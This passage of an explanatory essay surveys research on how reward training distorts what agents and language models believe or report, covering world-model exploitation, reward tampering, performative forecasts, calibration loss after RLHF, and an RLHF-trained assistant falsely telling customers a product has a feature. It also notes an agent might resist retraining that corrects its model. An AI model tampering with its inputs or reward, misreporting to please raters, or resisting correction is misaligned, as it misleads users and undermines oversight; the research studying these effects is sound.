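Reading one's way into a belief is indirect control, as Pascal recommended. Byrnes also describes a version that involves no plan to believe anything. Someone believes X and finds it unpleasant to doubt X. They have learned from experience that a good argument against X might make them doubt it, so the argument becomes unappealing and they don't read it. He gives the same explanation for why people rarely look for flaws in their own designs. To find out how a widget might fail, they have to keep its failure in mind, which is unpleasant, whereas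 someone working out how to open a coconut is thinking about something they want. Anxious parents who imagine one accident after another are an exception, which Byrnes attributes to involuntary attention.

Even with separate training, reward can shape beliefs by influencing what a system observes, as it did when Ned learned to keep his eyes shut. This is one reason Byrnes doubts that anyone can build a capable system whose desires never affect its beliefs. If a system can direct its own thinking and choose what to learn from, its motives will have some effect on what it learns. If it can't, he doubted in 2023 that it could do original science at a human level. He gave GPT-4 as an example of a system without this control, whereas an agent that runs its own searches and experiments has it. The argument doesn't establish how large the bias must be, and it could be small. People seldom fool themselves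 about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Byrnes expects more bias on subjects like politics, where a false belief doesn't immediately hurt the person who holds it.

His remedy for people is to make being wrong less painful and checking more attractive. *World Models* suggests something similar for machines, using the world model's prediction error as a reward so that the agent seeks out situations the model predicts poorly. However, an agent could earn this reward forever by watching random static. The paper also mentions rewarding improvement in the model, which avoids this problem because static never becomes more predictable.

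Designers can also collect the data without pursuing the task. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a robot world model that learned from autonomous play. The researchers tested it by running a range of robot policies, each 20 times in reality and 50 times in the model. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88. This shows that the model's predictions are useful for distinguishing better policies from worse ones. The predictions could still be too optimistic, since adding ten points to every predicted success rate wouldn't change the correlation.

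### Planning on the model's mistakes

Choosing the action with the highest estimate favours overestimates, as the earlier example of two worthless actions showed. With ten worthless actions, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by 1, the highest estimate is 1 too high in 1,023 of 1,024 cases. A more thorough search therefore makes model exploitation worse.

Ha and Schmidhuber encountered this problem when they trained a controller inside a model of the video game Doom. The player dodges fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They trained the model on 10,000 episodes of random play. They then trained the controller with an evolutionary method, which tries variations and keeps the better ones, so there was no reward-maximising gradient in the system. The controller still found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing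 in some episodes, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. It also had access to the model's entire hidden state, which made these exploits easier to find.

The designers responded by making the model more random, using a setting called temperature.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
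| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the trained controller did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.1 (the first row), the model's monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, so the controller doesn't need to find a trick, and the result isn't really a case of exploitation. At higher temperatures, the monsters shoot fireballs again and any trick becomes less reliable.

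*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment. It proves that if an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, a model is exploitable unless it gives all policies the same ranking as the real environment or gives them all the same value. This remains true if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best.

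The proof compares how a policy's value in the model and its value in reality change as the policy changes. If some small change raises the value in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two values must rank policies identically.

The theorem is less alarming than the title. If two rankings of policies differ, they must either order some pair in opposite ways or disagree about whether some pair is tied. The theorem rules out a model whose only disagreements are about ties, but it doesn't show that the reversals are large. It also doesn't apply to a model that is properly value equivalent for every policy, because such a model ranks all policies correctly, however badly it predicts the background.

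A second theorem deals with size. Let $\delta$ be the largest amount of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model and reality can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each way as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left side is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still carry much weight. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 gives a horizon of about 333. Ruling out reversals worth a tenth of the largest possible return at that horizon would require the model to misplace at most one part in 3,000 of the probability for any state and action. A model learned from images is unlikely to be that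 accurate everywhere. But the theorem describes the worst case, and most errors will do much less damage.

Model exploitation has become a practical problem in robotics, where developers now train policies inside models that generate video. *WoVR* (2026) shows one such model generating a successful grasp from actions that fail on the real robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) measures this kind of error on 240 recorded action sequences from four robot policies, using a simulator as ground truth. A line fitted to the baseline model's results implies that a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. The actions were fixed in advance, so no planner was searching for the model's errors. A planner that searched for them would probably be misled more. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, with almost no overall bias.

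Training in an imperfect model can still improve a policy. In a simulated comparison in *HaWMPO* (2026), a robot policy succeeded 48.7% of the time before training in a world model. After training, it succeeded 56.8% of the time with an earlier method, WMPO, and 60.9% with a version of WoVR that lacked one of its original components. With HaWMPO, which accounts for the model's false outcomes during training, it succeeded 63.7% of the time.

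The usual defence is pessimism about whatever the model doesn't know. A designer can train an ensemble, a set of models that learn from the same data but start from different random parameters. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. The planner then works with a reduced reward,

$$r_{\text{pess}}(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A stricter method, MOReL, treats any transition that is too uncertain as a dead end. An ensemble offers no protection against an error that all its members share, which can happen because they learn from the same recordings.

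An agent that learns only from recordings may need to be cautious about its value estimates as well as its world model. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave such agents the true dynamics in place of a learned model. This left no model errors to exploit, yet every method that relied on penalties for uncertain dynamics failed in most environments. The paper attributes these failures to the use of short imagined sequences in training. Some states appear only at the end of a sequence, so training uses their estimated values as targets but never corrects those estimates. If one is too high, the error spreads back to earlier states.

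### Keeping the best performers

Anyone who reads the Doom table will choose a temperature of 1.15, because it gave the best results in the real game. That choice lets reward determine a property of the world model without a gradient. The model is chosen because it trains the best controller, even though it is too pessimistic, since players survive for 918 steps in it and 1,092 in the real game.

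When developers select models by real reward, a false belief can survive if it is useful or harmless. Selecting by predicted reward is more dangerous. Suppose a developer has 20 world models, and each predicts the score its agent will earn. The prediction errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 points. If the developer keeps the model with the highest prediction, that prediction will be too high by about 187 points on average, even if every model has a flawless stop-gradient.

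Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection among learners can undo a restriction that holds within each one. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and makes small random changes to every learner's settings, such as the learning rate.

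In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 on the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and removes all the error on the first in the next round. This lowers the total error if the first number's variance is more than 0.25. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not use this strategy, as expected from Demski's argument about the two channels. Learners trained with population-based training often did, especially in large populations with frequent selection.

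The other test was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point on the next round. The designers set the discount factor to zero so that only the immediate reward would count and the agent would defect. It defected when trained without selection, but often cooperated under population-based training.

This happened even when selection took place after every step, too soon to reward patience. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous round, and so has a higher score. Q-learning failed similarly without any selection, continuing to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A discount of zero therefore does not reliably stop an agent from influencing its future.

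They also simulated a news service whose recommendations change what readers like and which readers stay. Population-based training made the service predict clicks more accurately, but the service also changed its readers more. Among services with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed readers more than equally accurate ones trained without selection. They built this influence into the simulation, so the results don't show how strong the effect would be in reality.

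These learners changed the world to suit their predictions, which the restriction on their training was supposed to discourage, but none of them ended up with a false belief about the world. A single choice among 20 models conveys at most about 4.3 bits, which is too little to shape a model in detail. Population-based training is more powerful because it repeats the choice many times and copies the chosen models' parameters.

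Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment so that another learner benefits from its manipulation. This brought behavior in both tests nearly back to normal, although small populations with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

A simpler precaution is to select world models by their accuracy on recordings kept out of training, and to use reward only to choose between policies. The model selected this way will sometimes lead to worse decisions than a less accurate one, a problem known as objective mismatch.

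### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose that when a forecaster announces a probability $p$ for some event, the event then happens with probability

$$q=0.1+0.8p.$$

Only one forecast is accurate. If the forecaster says 0.5, the event happens with probability 0.5. The expected squared error of a forecast is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)=0.1+0.6\,p(1-p).$$

In the middle expression, the first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the event is.

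| Forecast | Actual probability | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast has the highest expected error of any forecast. A forecaster that minimises its error and accounts for its influence on the event will forecast 0 or 1. Both forecasts are slightly false, but they make the event easier to predict.

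A stop-gradient around $q$ treats $q$ as fixed, so the slope of the error is $2(p-q)$, or $0.4(p-0.5)$, and each downhill step moves the forecast towards 0.5. Without the stop-gradient, the slope is $-1.2(p-0.5)$, and each step moves the forecast away from 0.5 until it reaches 0 or 1. With a step size of 0.25, a forecast of 0.6 moves to 0.59 with the stop-gradient and to 0.63 without it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this conflict is normal. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster with no influence over events does best by reporting what it believes. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after the forecaster announces it. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the forecast with the best expected score is almost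 never a fixed point.

They then simulated forecasts over five outcomes in 948 randomly generated cases. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it led to was 0.10, on a scale where two forecasts that are each certain of a different outcome are 1.41 apart. These were toy cases, but the errors were often large enough to matter.

Choosing another scoring rule helps only in part. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can choose a rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they like, if there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But such a rule penalizes errors extremely unevenly, so an error near one probability might lower a forecaster's score millions of times as much as the same error near another. They also prove that for events with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily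 small errors.

A stop-gradient is the more practical remedy. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe a forecaster that adjusts its forecast to match its beliefs while its beliefs adjust to the forecast. This process can settle only at a fixed point, where the forecast and the beliefs agree. Training on historical data could produce such a forecaster, because its predictions can't change the past and so it never learns to steer events. But if developers train it by a policy gradient or Q-learning on its score, or search for the training settings that give the best scores, it will again learn to favour forecasts that make events predictable. The search for settings creates the same problem that Krueger and colleagues found with selection.

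A stop-gradient doesn't remove the problem from the earlier failing-bank example, where several forecasts are equally accurate. In a version from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasting a bank run with probability 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 is accurate if the forecast is announced. Under their formula for how readers react, a stop-gradient learner that starts a little below 0.6 settles at 0.1, and one that starts a little above settles at 0.9. Treutlein and Hudson think the safest forecasters would predict only things they can't influence.

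Companies already reach fixed points of this kind by retraining. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* describes a bank whose model predicts which borrowers will default. Applicants adjust their finances to suit the model, the bank retrains it on the new applicants, and applicants adjust again. If the process settles, the model is accurate for applicants who have adjusted to it. In the forecast example, a forecaster that starts at 0.9 and always announces the latest observed frequency would announce 0.82, then 0.756, and approach 0.5.

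The same method can fail badly when used to make decisions. ICLR Blogposts also considers a shop that uses a model to set prices. Suppose the shop sells 10 items a day at a price of 5 and loses 2 daily sales each time the price rises by 1. If each round of training treats current sales as fixed, a higher price always seems to bring in more money, so the price keeps rising towards 10, where nobody buys anything. A shop that accounted for its effect on demand would stay at 5 and earn 50 a day. Because ignoring one's own influence is useful in forecasting but harmful in pricing, there is good reason to train a world model and a policy differently.

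### Tampering with the camera or the model

An agent with enough access could get a false picture of the world more directly, by altering its own inputs. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Even when such a chain exists, the agent may not have that reason.

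In one of their examples, an agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. It sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal. The agent's action changes the camera, which changes the observation and therefore the reward.

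Separate training doesn't prevent this. A well-trained world model might represent the diamonds as fake, since adding a fifth one reveals what is really there. The agent's beliefs would then be accurate, but its reward would still come from the doctored picture.

One solution, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. An agent that knows the diamonds are fake then gets no reward from them. But its reward now depends on its world model, so the agent might get more reward by editing the model to include diamonds that don't exist.

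An agent that edited its world model to report more reward would be like the father in Williams's example paying the hypnotist. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues have the agent evaluate every imagined future with its current world model. Suppose the agent can either collect one real diamond or edit its model to report four. The second plan is worth 4 according to the edited model but nothing according to the current one, so the agent collects the real diamond, which is worth 1.

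Whether the agent has a reason to change its model or protect it from change depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a different model would lead it to act differently, it may have a reason to keep the model as it is. This discourages tampering, but it could also lead the agent to resist further training that would correct its mistakes. If the agent is instead made to plan as though its current model will direct all its future actions, it has no reason to change the model or protect it, but its plans rest on a false assumption about its future.

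These results require that the world model affect the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward function read the agent's beliefs correctly. For example, a model might record 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1). If retraining reversed the order, the model would record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and the reward function would misread it as 90% confidence in the second possibility and start rewarding the wrong behaviour. Even perfectly accurate retraining could therefore cause this error unless the designers updated the reward function at the same time. The analysis is theoretical, and Everitt and colleagues leave practical algorithms based on these principles to later work.

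A trained agent that could tamper might not want to. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes argues that training makes an agent want whatever it was thinking about when the reward arrived, which is not necessarily the reward itself. A child who enjoys candy learns to want candy, and may later learn that certain brain signals accompany the pleasure. By then the child already expects the reward from candy, so the reward is no longer a surprise that would make the child want the signals themselves.

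Byrnes therefore expects the agent to be something like a human, wanting more reward, other things being equal, but also wanting many other things. He suggests designers could try to find the concept of reward in the agent's world model and fix its appeal at neutral, though this would require much better tools for reading such models. Without that safeguard, the agent might still tamper with its reward if it could do so easily.

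## Language models trained on prediction and then on reward

Dreamer's designers can keep the policy's gradient out of the world model because the two have separate parameters. A large language model has no such division. It is a single network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Pretraining adjusts its weights to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. For a prompt $x$ followed by tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

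$$L_{\text{pre}}=-\sum_i\log p_\theta(y_i\,|\,x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

This is likelihood training, and a network can't do it well without learning a lot about the world that the text describes. Developers then train the same weights by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y|x)\,R(y),$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for a complete answer $y$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.

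This reward-maximising gradient can change the weights that store what the model learned in pretraining, which is the same problem Ned had. False beliefs tend to lower the model's reward when a program checks its answers, but a human rater may reward a pleasant falsehood, so RLHF seems more dangerous.

Reward training could also change a model's answers without changing its beliefs. A token's probability is a prediction about text after pretraining, but after reinforcement learning it is the probability of an action that may earn reward. When that probability changes, the information inside the network may have changed, or the network may only have learned to answer differently. Most experiments look only at the answers, so they may not distinguish between these two cases.

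### Why prediction produces calibrated answers

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pretraining should produce this property. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The average loss on whether the answer is right is

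$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696.$$

Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when it can't reduce the loss by raising or lowering the probability of its leading answer as a function of its confidence in that answer. It is a further assumption that training finds such an adjustment when one exists. Before it writes the first word, the model needs some estimate of which answer it will give, because that determines which words to make less likely.

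Reward works differently. Suppose the only other candidate answer is right the remaining 40% of the time. If the model gives its leading answer with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.6p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.2p,$$

which is highest when $p$ is 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards always giving an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. This doesn't require a false belief. Someone who knew that a coin landed heads 60% of the time would also do best by guessing heads on every toss.

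Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that when nothing in the objective favours variety, a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one correct answer. Spreading the probability over several correct answers would earn the same reward, so collapse onto one answer isn't inevitable, but the reward doesn't prevent it.

### Calibration before and after post-training

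OpenAI's 2023 paper on GPT-4 was an early report of the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning (training a model on examples of good answers) and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the pattern in over 650 evaluations, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Models with only pretraining were well calibrated at every size when they answered directly, but many models with further training were overconfident. In one comparison of three related models, the pretrained model and the one tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than the one that had also learned from people's preferences.

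However, calibration can fail even without training on reward. When pretrained models reasoned in writing before answering maths problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it made up too small a share of the samples. This is consistent with the theory, because a model can't predict its answer before working through the problem. The method samples answers, so it can detect a change in what a model reports but can't show that its beliefs have changed.

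In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of Olmo 2, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The researchers used the average probability the model gave to the tokens in an answer as its confidence. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. The first column of numbers shows this calibration error on trivia questions.

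| Latest stage of training | Calibration error | Error after mapping the internal state back |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 0.163 | 0.058 |
| Preferences | 0.196 | 0.027 |
| Verifiable rewards | 0.212 | 0.031 |

About three quarters of the final error was present before training on preferences or rewards began. This fits poorly with the comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which tuning on examples did little harm, though the two groups measured confidence differently.

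For the last column, Tan and colleagues recorded the final internal states of the trained model and the pretrained model on the same text. They fitted a linear map from the trained model's state to the pretrained model's, then fed the mapped state into the pretrained model's output layer. The resulting confidence was nearly as accurate as the pretrained model's own confidence in the same answers, which had an error of 0.027 for the last version. A linear map could hardly have recovered this information if reward training had erased it.

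This comes closer to measuring belief than sampling answers does, but it shows only that the information remains in the trained model, not that the model uses it. The method also can't recover information the pretrained model lacked. On three harder sets of questions, the error after mapping was 0.20 to 0.27, compared with 0.16 to 0.23 for the pretrained model.

Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B through RLVR. Its average confidence on competition maths problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly overconfident before RLVR, so the training worsened an existing problem.

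### Paying for accurate confidence

A reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added one. Their models write an answer and a confidence $q$, and receive

$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is highest when $q=p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its real chance of being so.

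With a logarithmic penalty, the model could earn more by being wrong on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being correct would earn an average of $0.5-0.693=-0.193$, even with an accurate confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0.

The researchers further trained a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They also tested it on six other question sets.

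| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness reward improved calibration on HotpotQA, but only because the model got more answers right. In both evaluations, its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers (37% and 46%), as would happen if it reported near certainty every time. When one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer are picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The probabilities that the same model gave to the tokens of its answers were higher for the right one 72% of the time, so the network evidently had information that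 its stated confidence left out. Reward training isn't the only cause, since the pretrained model's stated confidence was higher for the right answer only 54% of the time.

The last row shows that a reward-maximising gradient can make reports more accurate when accuracy earns the reward. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of correct answers on HotpotQA. Ma and colleagues did find a loss on maths problems, which they blame on a conflict between answering correctly and being well calibrated. A model's more confident answers tend to be its correct ones, so a step that makes correct answers more likely also raises its average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lowering that confidence.

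Their solution rewards the reasoning for correctness and the stated confidence for accuracy, and applies each reward's gradient only to the tokens that reward scores. On five sets of maths problems, it cut calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR. Both gradients still change the same weights, so this isn't separate training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) goes further by removing reward maximisation from the confidence estimate. It reads the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and fits it to whether the answers were correct, so the confidence is trained by a reward-prediction gradient. Accuracy and calibration both improved.

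### Paying for approval

RLHF can reward confidence directly. The reward usually comes from a second network trained to predict people's ratings. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes evidence that such networks often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the answers are correct.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what a model believes separately from what it says. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In their experiment, an assistant, a version of Llama-3-8b, helps a customer who wants a product with a certain feature. The assistant's private information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it lacks the feature, or doesn't settle the question. The table gives the share of cases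 in which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

RLHF had trained the assistant to satisfy the customer straight away, and more than 80% of its answers now received the top rating.

To estimate belief, Liang and colleagues put the same question to the model in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then calculated

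$$\text{Bullshit Index}=1-|r|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between this probability and what the assistant told the customer. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting the truth, rather than lost track of it.

The experiment can in principle detect a changed belief, because the multiple-choice answers would change too. But those answers are also outputs of the trained weights, and RLHF may have left them unchanged only because no customer rated them. The facts were also in the assistant's prompt, so the experiment tests whether the model could still use information it was given, and provides little evidence about what happened to its knowledge from pretraining.

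Reward training can also affect written reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that models rewarded for behaviour that conflicted with rules they received later wrote plausible justifications for breaking those rules and played down the harm. A person who reasoned this way might come to believe the justification. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it cannot show whether any belief changed as well.

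### Valuing predicted observations

The evidence so far fits a change in what models report better than a change in what they believe, but an agent that plans needs accurate predictions whatever it reports. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restores the division between policy and world model that ordinary language models lack. Its agent, WM-PPO, has a policy, a world model and a critic, which estimates value as in Dreamer. Each is a separate adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the same frozen language model.

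The agent plays text games in which it receives 1 for completing a task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so the value of a situation is the probability of success from there. At each step of training:

1. The policy proposes four actions, and the agent takes the first.
2. The world model predicts the text that would follow each different action.
3. The critic estimates the probability of success from each predicted situation.
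4. The update makes the action with the highest estimate more likely and the others less likely.

If all four actions differ, the best one receives a weight of $+\tfrac34$ and the others $-\tfrac14$ each. The critic also learns from the average of the four estimates.

Always favouring the highest estimate can lead to model exploitation, so the program checks the estimates against real outcomes. It replays some episodes up to a chosen step, tries a different action and plays on to the end. It then scales the weights by how much better the preferred actions did in earlier checks, separately for large, medium and small differences between estimates. In ScienceWorld, a game of elementary science tasks, the preferred action had the better result in 84% of late checks with large differences between estimates, excluding ties. When the differences were smaller, it did little better than chance.

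One task required the agent to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. Focusing on the air doesn't end the game, but the agent can't move the air into a box. Critics from three training runs assigned focusing on the air values of 0.03 to 0.34, compared with 0.54 to 0.80 for walking to the hallway. When the researchers continued the game 24 times from each choice, the agent never succeeded after focusing on the air and succeeded 19 times after walking to the hallway.

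The program computes the predictions and their values without gradients, so the policy's training can't change the world model. The world model is trained only to reduce its error in predicting the next observation. In ScienceWorld the observations include a progress score, so the model learns to predict something close to reward, but it learns this from its prediction errors.

The table gives success rates when the policy acts alone, choosing its most probable output at each point. ALFWorld is a simpler game of household tasks.

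| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |
| WM-PPO without the extra training for the critic | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| Same, but estimating each action's value directly | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| Same, but with a world model frozen early on | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| PPO with a prediction loss in the policy's own weights | 85.4% | 35.6% |
| PPO, a standard method without a world model | 63.5% | 39.3% |

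PPO took about as many real steps as WM-PPO in ALFWorld and somewhat fewer in ScienceWorld. When given more steps than WM-PPO in both games, PPO reached 83.1% in ALFWorld and 43.8% in ScienceWorld.

The method in the fifth row comes closest to a test of shared weights. It trains the same weights on prediction and reward, and it worked almost as well as WM-PPO in ALFWorld but didn't help in ScienceWorld. But it never uses its predictions to compare actions, and Gao and colleagues ran it only once in each game, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights.

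The frozen world model, also tested once per game, did badly because the policy kept reaching situations that the model hadn't learned about. A separate world model therefore has to keep learning from the agent's experience, and reward then influences which situations the model learns from. WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO. Both games are deterministic, which makes it easy to replay an episode and test another action.

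### Predicting the reward directly

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It studies agents that write machine-learning programs, run them and keep the best. Because a run can take hours, some agents ask a language model to reason about how two programs would run and choose one. Lee and colleagues instead train a judge, ForeCritic, to read the task and both programs and return the probability that each would score higher, without predicting how the programs would run.

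They prove that imagining the run can't add evidence. Let $\eta_k$ be the probability that program $k$ would win, given everything known beforehand. If a judge picks program $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, its chance of being right is

$$\sum_k\pi_k\eta_k\le\max_k\eta_k.$$

If the available information makes one program 70% likely to win, imagining the programs running cannot raise a judge's accuracy above 70%. A real judge may score well below that, so reasoning about the run could still improve its accuracy.

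Predicting the run can also do harm, much as likelihood training chose the lamp over the door in the earlier example. Suppose each program's log has one entry for success and ten for progress. Program A succeeds with probability 0.8, but each of its progress entries is positive with probability only 0.1. For program B, the figures are 0.3 and 0.9. A model so limited that it must give all of a program's entries the same probability settles on the averages:

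$$\frac{0.8+10(0.1)}{11}\approx0.16,\qquad \frac{0.3+10(0.9)}{11}\approx0.85.$$

It then prefers B. The same model trained only on success prefers A.

Lee and colleagues trained ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs, using the results of real runs. On 12,438 other pairs, it chose the better program 79.4% of the time, up from 54.5% before this training. When neither program had appeared in training, it chose correctly 71.5% of the time. General-purpose language models scored 53% to 62%, but they hadn't been trained on these results, and Lee and colleagues didn't train a world model on the same runs. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for learning from real outcomes than for skipping the prediction of those outcomes.

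Gao and colleagues made a closer comparison, between a version that predicted observations and one that estimated values directly. When large differences between estimates led to different real outcomes in ScienceWorld, the first version favoured the successful action 85% of the time and the second 76%. The difference in overall success was small. The world model can learn from observations at every step, even in failed episodes, whereas direct estimates are learned only from final results. But a program's log may contain far more irrelevant detail, which favours Lee and colleagues' approach.

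They also put ForeCritic inside three existing agents and ran each agent once on ten tasks. In two of the agents, it replaced nearly all the runs during the search. Average time per task fell from 3,164 to 725 seconds in one and from 3,711 to 497 in the other, and average scores changed by less than 0.01. In the third agent, it replaced a language-model judge, and the average score rose from 0.527 to 0.607. A different judge that was right on only 56% of pairs lowered the scores of all three agents.

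ForeCritic is well calibrated even though it learned only from reward. Before training, its average confidence was 89%, but its accuracy was 54.5%. After training, its calibration error was 0.025, and the choices it made with at least 90% confidence were right 95.2% of the time. Its training used a reward-prediction gradient, which corrects overconfidence.

If developers started scoring programs by speed instead of accuracy, ForeCritic would need new results to learn from. With a new goal, Gao and colleagues might be able to keep their world model and retrain only the critic and the policy. Neither group tested such a change.
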